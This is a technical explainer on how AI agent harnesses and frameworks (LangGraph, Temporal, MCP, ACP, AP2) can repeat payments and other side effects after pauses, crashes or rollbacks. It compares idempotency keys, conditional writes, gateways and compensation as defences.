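A manager may take hours to approve a payment, so the agent's harness usually saves its state, stops, and continues once the manager answers, perhaps on another machine. If it resumes from a state saved before the payment was made, it can pay the supplier again, even though no reply was lost and nobody decided to retry.

### A crash between two checkpoints

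A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run's state, such as the conversation so far, the results of finished steps and the step that comes next. For invoice 1042, the morning might go like this:

| Time | What happens | Latest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Harness asks the manager and stops | Waiting for approval |
| 11:30:00 | Manager approves, harness continues | Approved, not paid |
| 11:30:02 | Payment service debits $480 | Approved, not paid |
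| 11:30:03 | Success reply arrives | Approved, not paid |
| 11:30:04 | Harness saves the result | Paid |

If the harness crashes at 11:30:03, it loses the success reply, which it had only in memory. It then restarts from "approved, not paid" and pays again, for a total of $960. The harness can't prevent this with a single transaction, because its checkpoints and the company's money are in different systems.

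The number of repeated steps depends on how often the harness saves. LangChain's *Durable execution* describes three settings for this in LangGraph, the company's library for building agents. With "exit", LangGraph saves only when the run ends or pauses. With "async", it saves each step while the next one is already running, and with "sync", it saves each step before the next one starts. Suppose an agent pays ten approved invoices of $480 each, one per step, and crashes just after the tenth payment. Under "exit", LangGraph has saved none of the steps, so a restart repeats all ten payments and pays out an extra $4,800. Under "sync", a restart could repeat only the tenth.

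### LangGraph runs the step again

A LangGraph program is made of nodes, which are functions that each carry out one step. A node asks for approval by calling "interrupt", which saves the state and stops the run until somebody answers. LangGraph then reruns the whole node from its first line instead of continuing from the pause. LangChain therefore advises developers to put side effects after the pause or in a separate node, or to make them idempotent.

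Suppose one node pays invoice 1042, which the manager has already approved, and then pauses for the manager to decide whether it should email the supplier. When the manager answers, the node runs again from its beginning and pays the invoice a second time, even though there was no crash or network fault. If the node pauses twice, it runs three times and the supplier receives three payments totaling $1,440.

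A developer can also wrap the payment in a task, a unit of work whose result LangGraph saves. According to LangChain's *Functional API overview*, when a run resumes, LangGraph restores the results of finished tasks but may rerun a task that started and did not finish.

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested LangGraph 1.2.9 and four other frameworks, mostly with scripted steps in place of a model, and counted side effects separately from the frameworks' own records. LangGraph didn't repeat finished steps when a run resumed after a pause, but it did after a crash, even if it had already saved the finished step's result. One test program saved data five times, and killing it after any of the first four saves led to a repeat. Khan counts this as a violation of the promise in LangGraph's documentation that successful nodes won't run again. LangChain has released newer versions of LangGraph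 since those tests, so the behaviour may have changed.

CrewAI, another framework, repeated a finished step after a crash, but the agent's own state did not show the duplicate. CrewAI had recalculated that state from the beginning, so the final figure was correct. A company that checked only such an agent's records would conclude that it had paid invoice 1042 once.

### Temporal records finished steps

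Temporal is a durable workflow engine, which is software that logs a long-running program's progress so that the program can continue after a crash. The program is called a workflow, and each step that acts on the outside world is called an Activity. A program called a worker runs both. After a crash, a worker reruns the workflow's code from the start, but when it reaches an Activity that has already finished, Temporal supplies the logged result instead of running the Activity again. If the workflow pays invoice 1042 in one Activity and then waits for the manager's next answer, it doesn't pay again when the answer comes.

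According to Temporal's *Activity Definition*, if a worker completes an Activity but crashes before reporting it, Temporal runs the Activity again, which can result in a duplicate charge. Until the outcome is recorded, you can't tell from the log whether the Activity has started. Temporal's *Events and Event History* explains that a running Activity appears only as scheduled, because the entry for its start is added together with the entry for its outcome.

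Temporal can't detect a worker's crash directly, so it waits for a time limit to pass and then starts another attempt. If the limit is 30 seconds and the payment service takes 40, the second attempt begins while the first is still running, and both may pay.

AWS offers similar software with an option that avoids the second attempt. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* explains that the software records that a step is starting, waits for the record to be confirmed, and only then runs the step. After a crash, it reports an interruption instead of running the step again. With retries turned off, this option guarantees that the step runs at most once, not exactly once as AWS says, because if the crash comes after the record is saved but before the request is sent, the supplier never receives it.

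Developers can also run LangGraph on top of Temporal, with each node as an Activity, but a node that Temporal retries still starts from its first line. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* describes another way that steps can repeat in very long runs. To keep the log from growing too large, the workflow can start a fresh execution and hand over the results of finished steps. If several steps had identical inputs, only the first reuses its old result and the others run again. A company that had paid two identical $480 deposits could then pay one of them again, for a total of $1,440.

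### Where to create and save the key

In both designs, an idempotency key prevents the second payment if the harness follows this order:

1. After the manager approves, create the key in a step of its own.
2. Save the key and wait until the save is complete.
3. Send the payment with the saved key, in a separate step.
4. Save the result.

A key generated in the payment step doesn't work, because the step generates another one when it runs again. LangChain gives the example of a random number that is 5 before a pause and 7 after it, unless it was generated in a task. In LangGraph, the key should therefore be generated in its own task or node. The "sync" setting matters here too, because under "async" the payment may go out before LangGraph has saved the key. In Temporal, an Activity can generate the key. Some versions also have Side Effects, which record the result of a short calculation and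 return it whenever the workflow reruns its code.

The table gives the total paid for invoice 1042. It assumes that the payment service honours keys and still has this one on record.

| After the payment | LangGraph, no key | Temporal, no key | Either, with a saved key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run pauses and resumes | $960 if the same node paid outside a task | $480 | $480 |
| Crash before the result is saved | $960 | $960 | $480 |
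| Crash after that, but before the next full checkpoint | $960 in Khan's tests | $480 | $480 |
| Someone returns the run to a point before the payment | $960 | $960 | $480 or $960 |

### Going back on purpose

The last row has two possible totals because the key is part of the saved state. Operators sometimes send a run back to an earlier point to fix a mistake or try another approach. LangGraph then reruns everything after the chosen checkpoint, including model calls and requests to outside services, according to LangChain's *Use time travel*. Temporal's similar Reset function ends the execution and starts a new one with a copy of the log up to the chosen point. If the operator goes back to a point after step 2, the restored state includes the key and the total stays at $480. If the operator goes back further, the harness creates a new random key and the supplier receives $960.

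Temporal suggests building the key from the Activity's identifier and the Run ID, which identifies one execution of the workflow. That key is enough when a worker crashes. But according to Temporal's *Workflow Id and Run Id*, the Run ID changes when an operator resets the workflow or the whole workflow retries, so the key would change too. The Workflow ID stays the same. The developer chooses it and can give it a business meaning, such as "pay-invoice-1042". A key made from the Workflow ID and a fixed name for the payment step survives a reset to any point, but it has the drawbacks of any order key.

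The manager's approval can survive a reset too. In the LangGraph integration, the approval reaches the workflow as a signal, a message from outside. Reset can copy signals into the new execution, even those that arrived after the chosen point. The new execution could then treat the old approval as covering its own payment, without asking the manager. LangGraph prompts the manager again if the run goes back to a point before the question.

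In Khan's tests, however, asking again didn't always help. LangGraph 1.2.9 stored a second answer for the same checkpoint but acted on the first. In a trial with a Claude model, the second answer changed a value, and the tool ran again with the old one. Khan reproduced the fault in all 80 runs with two Claude models. If the manager had approved $480 and then gone back to change the amount to $240, such an agent would have paid another $480.

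### A restored agent writes a new request

When an ordinary program goes back to an earlier point, it computes the same payee, amount and payment note as before, and only random values and timestamps differ. A language model generates the request again, so the payee, amount or note may change. After a crash, the harness can send the original request if it saved the model's output, but it has to call the model again if the run goes back to a point before that output.

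This affects the choice of key. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, a guideline for agents, recommends hashing the workflow's identifier, the task type and the request body. The agent can recompute this key after a rollback, but like any content hash, it changes if the model rewords the request. Rewording doesn't affect a saved random key, but a rollback can erase it.

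In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what a restored agent does. Their agent, the coding tool Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B, made transfers at a simulated bank. It supplied a random reference with each transfer, which the bank used to recognise repeats. In all ten trials where the harness restored the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, the agent sent the money again with a new reference and the bank accepted it. There were no duplicates in ten trials without a restore.

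The ten-out-of-ten result is less surprising than it sounds, because the agent chose its reference after the checkpoint. The restore erased that reference, and an ordinary program would also have generated a new one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents "inevitably" produce different calls after a restore, which is too strong a claim for ten trials with one model. But the experiment does show why an agent that handles errors well may still repeat a request after a restore. The frontier models that avoided duplicates after a lost reply did so by checking the service's records after they saw a timeout. A restored agent has seen no error, so it has no particular reason to check.

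Zheng and colleagues propose a program, also called ACRFence, that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores fields that normally vary, such as references and times, and looks at those that express intent, such as the recipient and the amount. There are three outcomes:

- If the call means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the logged response and doesn't repeat the action.
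- If it differs in substance, for example in the recipient, ACRFence blocks it, shows the agent the log and requires an explicit fork, meaning a new branch of the run.
- If it would reuse an approval that the agent has already spent, ACRFence tells the agent so before it makes the call.

Zheng and colleagues have not built or tested this program, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call or be fooled. Two genuine deposits of $480 would also be hard for this program to handle. For payments with an invoice number, a key built from that number achieves the main goal without a second model.

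### Keeping the record of use out of reach

A restore also brings back the approval token, but the agent has no memory of having used it. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only the token's signature accepted both reuses, while one that kept its own record of used tokens rejected every reuse. In an October 2026 audit, Kodathala and colleagues found that several agent runtimes tie single use of an approval to run state that can be restored.

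The record that an approval was used must therefore be stored where a restore cannot roll it back, such as in the payment service's own database or a separate ledger like CapLease's. A "used" mark in the agent's checkpoint is not enough, because a restore erases it along with the agent's record of the payment.

LangChain gives similar advice for companies that handle approvals in a separate system. One node should submit the payment to that system and save its identifier before another node pauses the run. When the run resumes, the harness should treat the manager's answer only as a sign that the manager has returned, and use the saved identifier to look up the actual decision. If the decision is still pending, the harness should pause again instead of submitting a second payment.

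A shared record also protects against two machines resuming one run at the same time, for instance when the approval page sends the manager's click twice. Khan delivered the same approval to between two and 16 processes at nearly the same moment. Over 400 rounds, LangGraph produced 2,628 side effects when it should have produced 400. LangGraph doesn't durably record that an approval has been used until the approved step finishes, so every process that starts during a slow payment finds the approval unused. Khan wrote an optional add-on that claims the approval in the shared database before any step runs. With two processes, it let one proceed and refused the other in all ten rounds on each of two databases.

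The record must still allow deliberate repeats. A second approval for the same checkpoint may be an accidental copy, which should have no effect, or a request for a new branch, which should create one. Khan proves that if the two messages are identical, no program can handle both correctly, because it cannot tell them apart. Even a program that guesses at random will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. An operator who wants a new branch must therefore mark the request as such, as ACRFence would require.

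Restoring the service's own database from a backup can also erase the record. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after a restore. If the payment service restored a copy from 11:00, it would lose the record of the 11:30 payment, although another bank might already have the money. The service could refuse every approval token issued before the restore, though some managers would then have to be asked again. But a harness may legitimately retry with an old idempotency key, so the service would have to compare its records with the other bank's before accepting retries.

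## What can be done when a service accepts no idempotency key?

Saving a key doesn't help if the service ignores it. In the simulated services of *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept a key, and Li suspects that many real services do worse. The best alternative is to change the request so that repeating it does no harm. Failing that, the sender can try to find out what happened to the first request before retrying, or undo a duplicate afterwards, but these methods all miss some cases.

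### Requests that are safe to repeat

A sender can sometimes make an operation idempotent by stating the result it wants instead of a change. Repeating "raise the supplier's credit limit by $1,000" adds another $1,000 each time, while repeating "set the limit to $5,000" sets the same limit each time. Similarly, repeating "deploy the new release" may start a second deployment, but "production should run version 4.2" requires no further work once that version is running.

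A request that executes late can still overwrite a newer change. Suppose the agent's request to set the limit to $5,000 times out at 09:00 and a retry succeeds at 09:01. At 09:05 a colleague lowers the limit to $3,000. If the original request executes at 09:10, the limit goes back to $5,000.

When a request creates a new record, the client can choose the record's identifier, provided that the service accepts each identifier only once. The agent could then create a payment called "invoice-1042" and safely repeat the request. This works like an order key and has the same problem with instalments, but it prevents duplicates for as long as the record exists.

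The final record may also not show repeated work. Song Xu tested three operations on a simulated service whose replies were lost or late, using simple runtimes that resent the request without any protection. In each set of 50 trials, the service added a second alert in all 16 alert trials and wrote a support ticket twice in all 17 ticket trials, though the second ticket write may have left the same values as the first. If such a service emailed the customer at every write, the customer would get two emails.

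### Conditional writes

The third operation in those tests moved a case from one status to the next, and the service carried it out only once in each of the 17 trials. The request was conditional on the case's current status, so the service rejected the repeat. The If-Match header similarly makes a request conditional on a version tag.

The service checks the condition at the moment of the write. This also protects against late commits and redelivery, because the first copy of the request to execute changes the status and the other copies fail. But a refusal doesn't show who changed the status, so the sender may still have to read the record.

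The condition has to be on something that the write itself changes. If Alder holds both the invoice and the money, "pay invoice 1042 if it is open" prevents a second payment, as long as Alder marks the invoice as paid in the same step. If the invoice exists only in the accounting service, a condition there can't stop Alder from paying twice.

### Asking about one request

Some services offer a status query, which returns the state of a particular request, such as "processing", "paid" or "failed". It can show a payment request that the service has received but not completed, which would be missing from a list of completed payments. To use the query, the sender needs an identifier that it knew before sending the request. If the service supplies the identifier only in its reply, the sender can't make the query when that reply is lost.

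A retry is safe after a result of "failed" if that means no money moved and none will. It isn't safe after "not found", because the request may still be on its way. In the design in *From Evidence to Effect* (2026), an action with an unknown outcome therefore keeps its reservation and can be retried only after authoritative confirmation that the effect is absent. A service could make "not found" final by rejecting any request that later arrives with that identifier, which would amount to cancelling the original request.

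### Checking before a retry

If the service has no status query, the sender can check whether the action took effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor and colleagues' study from August 2026, tested a wrapper that does this automatically. After an ambiguous error, the wrapper waits briefly and runs a check written for that action. It reports success if the check finds the effect, resends the request if the effect is missing, and waits and checks again if the result is inconclusive.

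The check has to cover the whole effect of the request. For an invoice record, that means confirming both the invoice number and the amount, because a write that stopped halfway may have left an incomplete row.

In one of the study's two simulated tasks, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The faults were timeouts after the request had gone out, delayed visibility, partial writes and conflicts with other processes. At the highest fault level, the probability of a timeout was 35%. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite was the only model tested, and it completed 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method, or 300 in total. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate.

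| Task | Faults | Retry without checking | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% |

The wrapper also raised the success rate on the customer task at the highest fault level from 64% to 100%.

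The comparison favors the wrapper because the prompt told the baseline agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, while the wrapper sent a key with every attempt. A separate test on the customer task suggests that checking matters most. Duplicates fell from about 42% to 20% when the agent checked but never retried, and to 28% with the full wrapper. Mansoor and colleagues describe the reduction as significant in every setting, but it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for the customer task at low and medium fault levels.

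Stronger models gain little from the wrapper because they already check. Li's version lowered the duplicate rate of the weaker MAI-Code from 40% to 35% but didn't lower it for any of the three frontier models in the same experiment.

### Mt. Gox and the withdrawals that seemed to fail

A read-back fails if it checks for the wrong thing. Mt. Gox, once the largest Bitcoin exchange, stopped withdrawals in February 2014 and filed for bankruptcy that month, with about 850,000 bitcoins missing. It blamed a bug in the Bitcoin software that could make a completed withdrawal appear to have failed.

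The explanation implies that the exchange tracked each withdrawal only by a hash of the whole transaction, including the signature. A signature can't cover itself, so anyone could change how it was encoded, for example by writing its length in more bytes, without making it invalid. The payment stayed the same, but its hash changed. An attack would work like this:

1. A customer requests a withdrawal, and Mt. Gox broadcasts the transaction.
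2. The customer copies it, changes the encoding and broadcasts the altered version.
3. The network confirms only one version, because both spend the same coins. If it confirms the altered one, the customer has the money.
4. Mt. Gox looks for the original hash, doesn't find it among the confirmed transactions and concludes that the withdrawal failed. It credits the customer's account or sends the coins again.

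Decker and Wattenhofer (2014), in *Bitcoin Transaction Malleability and MtGox*, checked this explanation against Bitcoin traffic they had recorded since January 2013 through connections to about 1,000 computers. They found such attacks on transactions worth 302,700 bitcoins, but only 1,811 of these bitcoins were involved before Mt. Gox stopped withdrawals. Most of the attacks came just after Mt. Gox's press release described the weakness, apparently from imitators. Since about 79% of attacks failed, Decker and Wattenhofer estimate that thieves could have taken only 386 bitcoins from Mt. Gox or anyone else before withdrawals stopped, less than 0.05% of the reported loss. Their data can't rule out attacks before 2013.

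The weakness was real, though it explains little of the loss. The standard Bitcoin software avoided it by tracking which coins had moved. Mt. Gox could also have retried safely by spending the same coins again, since the network would have confirmed only one of the two payments. A harness that checks on invoice 1042 should likewise search by payee and invoice number rather than by an identifier that another party can change.

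### Waiting and asking a person

If the service documents how long a request can remain in progress, the sender can wait that long before checking. This worked well in LIMBO when the delay was short and known.

A person can help only by finding out more than the agent can. A manager who opens the same list of payments will also find the payment missing, but one who calls the bank may learn that it is in a queue. When Li made LIMBO's operator stop answering, the agents' duplicate rate went from 28% to 26%, so the agents didn't retry more when they got no answer.

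### A gateway that records each action before sending it

The company can at least keep its own software from sending the payment twice by routing every payment through a gateway, the only program that has the connection and login for the payment service. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (Jiang, Pan and Wu, 2026) describes a platform that enforces a similar separation. Programs written by the model run without network access or passwords, so every outside call has to go through a broker.

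For invoice 1042, a gateway could work like this:

1. It saves the payee, the amount and the invoice number, with the status "prepared". It allows only one open record per invoice.
2. It changes the status to "sending" and waits until the change is saved.
3. It sends the request once, with automatic retries turned off.
4. It saves the result. If there is no clear result, it saves "unknown" and blocks further payments for this invoice until somebody resolves the matter.

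*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends the same order for a harness's log, with only one process writing to it at a time. A lock or a lease, which is a lock that expires, can enforce that limit. But *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that when a lease expires, it doesn't undo a request already sent. If the first process hangs and a second takes over, the second has to treat the payment's status as unknown.

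The block must also cover other payment services. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes a system that switches to another supplier after a definite failure but not after an unknown outcome. If Alder times out, it may already have made the payment, so paying through Birch could bring the total to $960.

After a crash, the gateway can resume safely in some cases. The table follows the three that *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes.

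| Record after the crash | What may have happened | What the gateway can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | It sent nothing | Start normally |
| "Prepared" | It sent nothing | Send the payment or drop it |
| "Sending", no result | The service paid, didn't pay or will pay later | Hold the payment until somebody finds out |

The gateway cannot resolve the last case on its own, because its record is the same whether it crashed just before sending the request or just after receiving the success message. Saving "sending" only after the request has gone out would be worse, because a crash in between would leave a completed payment marked "prepared", and the gateway would send it again. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the receiving service has to return the earlier result or converge on the same state, or else somebody has to reconcile the two records.

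*Nexus* (2026) reports an experiment that shows the remaining choice between holding a task and retrying it at the risk of a duplicate. The experimenters killed an agent after an outside service had saved a change but before the agent recorded it. A journal like the gateway's held the task, and no further changes occurred. When the caller requested retries anyway, the journal allowed them, and they produced six duplicates because the service ignored keys.

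A gateway that never resends a payment whose outcome is unknown makes each payment at most once, unless the network duplicates the request. Some suppliers will go unpaid until a person steps in. Keeping records also takes time. In fault-free trials on Linux, Song Xu's full runtime, which also stores tamper-evident records, completed 42 operations a second, compared with 319 for the simplest version. Even 42 a second is probably enough for a small company's invoices.

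### Refunds and other ways to undo an action

If a duplicate gets through, the agent can try compensation, which means taking another action to reverse it. A $480 refund from the supplier corrects the balance after a double payment, but in the meantime the company's account may have been overdrawn, or another payment may have failed for lack of money.

Compensation can also go wrong. A refund request can time out like any other, and a repeated refund would leave the supplier with nothing unless the service limits refunds to the original charge. If the agent tries to cancel a payment that is still in flight, the service may find nothing to cancel and make the payment later.

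Some actions can't be undone. The agent can't recall an email that the supplier has read; it can only send a correction. Software that automates compensation has to account for such actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs each tool call and looks for a matching action to undo it. If the system finds none, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. It would be safer to assume that the tool is irreversible, because the current default would dangerously treat sending an email as harmless.

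### Holding back irreversible actions

Another approach is to delay irreversible actions until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that sorts actions by whether it can undo or delay them. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately but holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

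In one test, the experimenters ran 500 trials in which the task was abandoned and the email should not have gone out.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Restarting from a checkpoint | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classified | 300 of 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 of 500 |
| No protection | 500 of 500 |

All of them delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older methods also sent no emails by mistake but needed more code for each tool. The fourth figure is high because compensation acts only after the email has been sent.

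Atomix's advantage was less clear on whole tasks. With GPT-4.1 handling retail customer service and a 30% chance of a fault in each call, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. Restarting from a checkpoint completed 16, and the other methods completed at most two.

Atomix can hold an email back so that it doesn't send a message about a booking that fell through, but this doesn't help if the reply is lost after Atomix releases the email. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues say that no software above the tools can prevent this, and they don't claim full exactly-once behaviour after a crash.

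*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also holds outgoing actions until it has checked the whole task. After a crash, it resends an action only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt did not complete. In the main test, it stopped all 45 risky workflows before any harm, while adapters based on existing defences stopped 14. Those workflows involved problems such as leaked secrets and mass deletions, so the result provides little evidence about duplicates.

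### Choosing a method for each action

Whether to resend a message depends partly on whether a duplicate or a missing message would do more harm. A second copy of a payment notice is a nuisance, while a missing alert about an outage can be serious, so an agent might resend the alert but not the notice. The table assumes the service accepts no idempotency key.

| Action | Before sending | After a timeout | After a duplicate |
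|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Record it in a gateway and include the invoice number | Block other payments for the invoice; wait out any documented limit, then search by invoice number; if still unclear, ask the bank | Request a refund and check for fees |
| Email | Hold it until the rest of the task has succeeded | Check sent mail after the documented lag; resend only if a missing email would be worse than two | Send a correction if the copy could mislead |
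| Database update | Set a value on condition that the version is unchanged, or create the record under a chosen identifier | Send the same request again; if the database refuses it, read the record | Remove the extra record or restore the value |
| Deployment | Request a named version instead of "deploy" | Check which version is running and whether a deployment is in progress | Cancel the extra deployment, or check that it did no harm |

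## What do tool and payment protocols for agents require?

A company can build these methods into its own software, but its agent also deals with tool servers, shops and payment firms that other people run. Protocols set the rules for these interactions, and they differ widely in what they require. In their specifications, the capitalized word MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks advice that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks an option.

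### MCP's idempotentHint

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool server can describe each tool with labels called annotations. One of them, idempotentHint, indicates that repeated calls with the same arguments have no additional effect, according to the MCP reference pages. This label would be accurate for a tool that sets an alarm's snooze time, but not for an ordinary payment tool.

Annotations are optional. If a tool has none, the client should assume that the tool can change or destroy things and that repeating a call is unsafe. A March blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives "Safe to retry on failure" as an example of what a client might conclude from the label. According to the post, many servers ship without annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they follow the cautious defaults.

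The label can also be wrong. When the annotations were first under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Even a truthful label doesn't prevent duplicates, because it only describes what the tool already does. If the payment tool's label is "false", the harness can detect that a retry is risky but can't make it safe. A "true" label covers only repeated calls with the same arguments, so the tool may pay again if the model rewords the payment note on its second attempt.

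### No standard key yet

Every MCP request has an ID, which only serves to match a reply to its request. A retry has to carry a new ID, so the ID can't serve as an idempotency key.

MCP nearly had a substitute for idempotency keys. In the original Tasks proposal, a design for long-running tool calls, the client chose an identifier for each task. If no reply arrived, the client could resend the request with the same identifier, and the server would return an error instead of starting a second task. The proposal called this the primary benefit of client-chosen identifiers, and warned that if servers chose them, a client would have no safe way to retry after a timeout.

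The current version does let servers choose. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) defines an optional extension in which the server replies to a tool call with a task ID, which the client uses to check the task's status. The server MUST save the task durably before it sends the ID. Once the ID arrives, losing a later reply does little harm, because checking the status again changes nothing. But if the first reply is lost, the client has no ID to check. It can't look for the task in a list either, because the extension removed the list method. Without sessions, many servers couldn't reliably tell which tasks belonged to which client.

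The extension has other limitations for payments. A server may delete a task once its stated lifetime ends, so a harness that came back on Monday might find the task gone. Chang and McCaffrey give examples with lifetimes of one minute and one hour. The server may also finish the work despite a request to cancel it.

In March 2026, MarlzRana (2026) published *wip*, trial code that added an optional "idempotencyKey" field to tool calls and a setting that made the client retry with the same key after a timeout. A maintainer closed the request the same day because the software kit can't add fields that the specification lacks. The maintainer explained that in November 2025 MCP's developers had left idempotency keys to a later proposal from the transports group, and that nobody had filed one yet.

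Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the July version, includes no such field. The protocol's regular schedule requires a proposal to be final two and a half months before a release, which would be mid-January for the March 2027 version. A standard key that misses that date would have to wait until at least September.

The US National Security Agency points out in its guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency. The agency says MCP leaves this to JSON-RPC, its message format, and to message queues, so developers may overlook it. JSON-RPC helps little because it has no rule for detecting duplicates.

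### What a tool server can do without one

A tool can take an idempotency key as an ordinary argument. In conference slides for MCP developers, Munjal recommends this for every tool with side effects and advises creating the key on the agent's side before the first attempt. The server has to save the key and the effect in one transaction. Such a tool could truthfully set `idempotentHint` to `true`, because a call with the same arguments would include the same key.

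The drawback is that a general-purpose harness doesn't recognize which argument is the key, so the model has to fill it in. In Li's LIMBO experiments, models usually reused the original key but occasionally generated a new one for a retry. A company that writes its own harness can avoid this by having the harness supply the key.

A tool server can also split the payment into two calls. MCP's guidance on tools suggests that a server return an identifier, called a handle, when it has to store something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. For invoice 1042, a first tool could create a draft payment and return its handle, and a second could take the handle and pay that draft at most once. If the reply to the first call is lost, the worst result is an unused draft. If the reply to the second is lost, the harness can repeat the call with the same handle. The invoice would be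 paid twice only if the agent created a new draft and paid that one too.

### The $480 payment through MCP, with a lost reply

MCP doesn't require anyone to approve a tool call. It says only that there SHOULD always be a person who can refuse one. A tool server that wants approval can ask for it through a method that MCP introduced in July, described in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026). With Alder as the payment service, invoice 1042 might go like this:

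1. At 09:00:00 the harness calls the payment tool. The request has the ID 1.
2. The tool server answers that it needs more input. It sends a question for the manager and a block of data called requestState, which the harness must return unchanged.
3. The manager approves at 09:04:00. The harness repeats the call with the ID 2, the manager's answer and the block.
4. The tool server checks the block and has Alder pay the supplier at 09:04:02.
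5. The connection breaks before the result reaches the harness.
6. The harness sends the call again with the ID 3, the same answer and the same block.

The July version made step 5 harder to recover from. Before then, a client could reconnect to a broken stream and collect the messages it had missed. Now it can't recover the reply, and clients "MUST re-issue" the lost request as a new one with a new ID. This probably means that a client that still wants the result has to start a new request. But a developer could easily take the rule literally and build an automatic retry, which would make the harness repeat a payment whose outcome it doesn't know.

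The connection may break before the server has finished its work. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server that is streaming its reply MUST treat a closed stream as a cancellation and SHOULD stop work as soon as practical. If the connection had broken at 09:04:01, the server might have stopped before paying. The harness can't tell a break at 09:04:01 from one at 09:04:03, and the server isn't allowed to send anything more about the cancelled request.

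The result of step 6 depends on how the tool server handles the block. Because the block affects whether money moves, the server MUST protect it against tampering, for example with a signature. To prevent replay, the server SHOULD also include in the block, and check, the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request. If the block is valid for ten minutes, the third call passes all of these checks because it comes from the same user and asks for the same payment, so the server pays again.

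According to the specification, these checks don't guarantee single use, and a server that needs a block to work only once MUST enforce that itself. The developer has to recognize that a payment needs this enforcement. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide to the method also leaves the replay policy to implementers.

| What the tool server does at step 6 | What the harness learns | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
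| Makes only the recommended checks | Payment succeeded | $960 |
| Also refuses a block it has already accepted | Approval already used | $480 |
| Sends Alder an idempotency key stored in the block | Payment succeeded | $480 |

The last option fits MCP's design best. The block is meant to let any copy of the tool server handle the repeated call without shared storage, which a record of used blocks would require. If the server instead creates a random key at step 2 and puts it in the protected block, every repeat brings back the same key, and Alder keeps the record. This works only while Alder honours the key. If the agent starts again from step 1, the server creates a new block with a new key and asks the manager again.

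MCP's audience rules require an access token to name the tool server. They have no effect here because all three calls go to the right server.

### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. It covers purchases an agent makes from a shop for a buyer. The agent opens a checkout session, the shop calculates the total, and the agent then sends a "complete" request to place the order.

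The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) defines an Idempotency-Key header that works much like Stripe's idempotency keys and the IETF's draft header. If a request reuses a key with different content, the shop returns a conflict error.

ACP also limits what the shop can charge. The buyer's card details go to a payment provider, such as Stripe, together with an "allowance", and the provider returns a token that the agent passes to the shop. In the first version, the allowance contained:

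- the reason, for which the only value was one-time use
- the highest amount and the currency
- the shop
- the checkout session
- an expiry time

If invoice 1042 were an order for $480 at the supplier's online shop, another shop couldn't use the token, and the supplier couldn't charge $4,800 with it or apply it to a different session. The payment provider has to enforce these limits because they restrain the shop.

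In ACP, an agent can recover from a lost reply fairly easily. It can repeat the "complete" request with the same idempotency key, or ask for the state of the checkout session, whose identifier it received before any money moved. If the session is complete, the order went through.

The controls don't catch a duplicate order if the agent gives up on the first session and starts the purchase again. The agent then gets a new session, key and token, so each control treats the second order as a separate purchase. The buyer could pay $960, depending on whether the agent's operator asks the buyer again before requesting another token.

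### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) are approvals that other parties can check later. The first version, from September 2025, had separate arrangements for buyers who were present and buyers who were not.

When the buyer is present, the shop signs the contents of the cart. The buyer's device then signs hashes of the cart and the payment details, which ties the approval to those items and that total. The shop's signature is a JWT with an audience, a jti and an expiry time. Google suggested a lifetime of five to 15 minutes. The buyer's signature has its own audience and nonce.

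These fields make it possible to detect a replay within those minutes, but only if the receiver records the values it has accepted.

A buyer who will be absent signs an "intent mandate" in advance. It describes what the agent may buy, can list the permitted shops, and has an expiry time. The agent may use it hours later, so expiry does much less to limit repeats, and someone has to count how many times the mandate is used.

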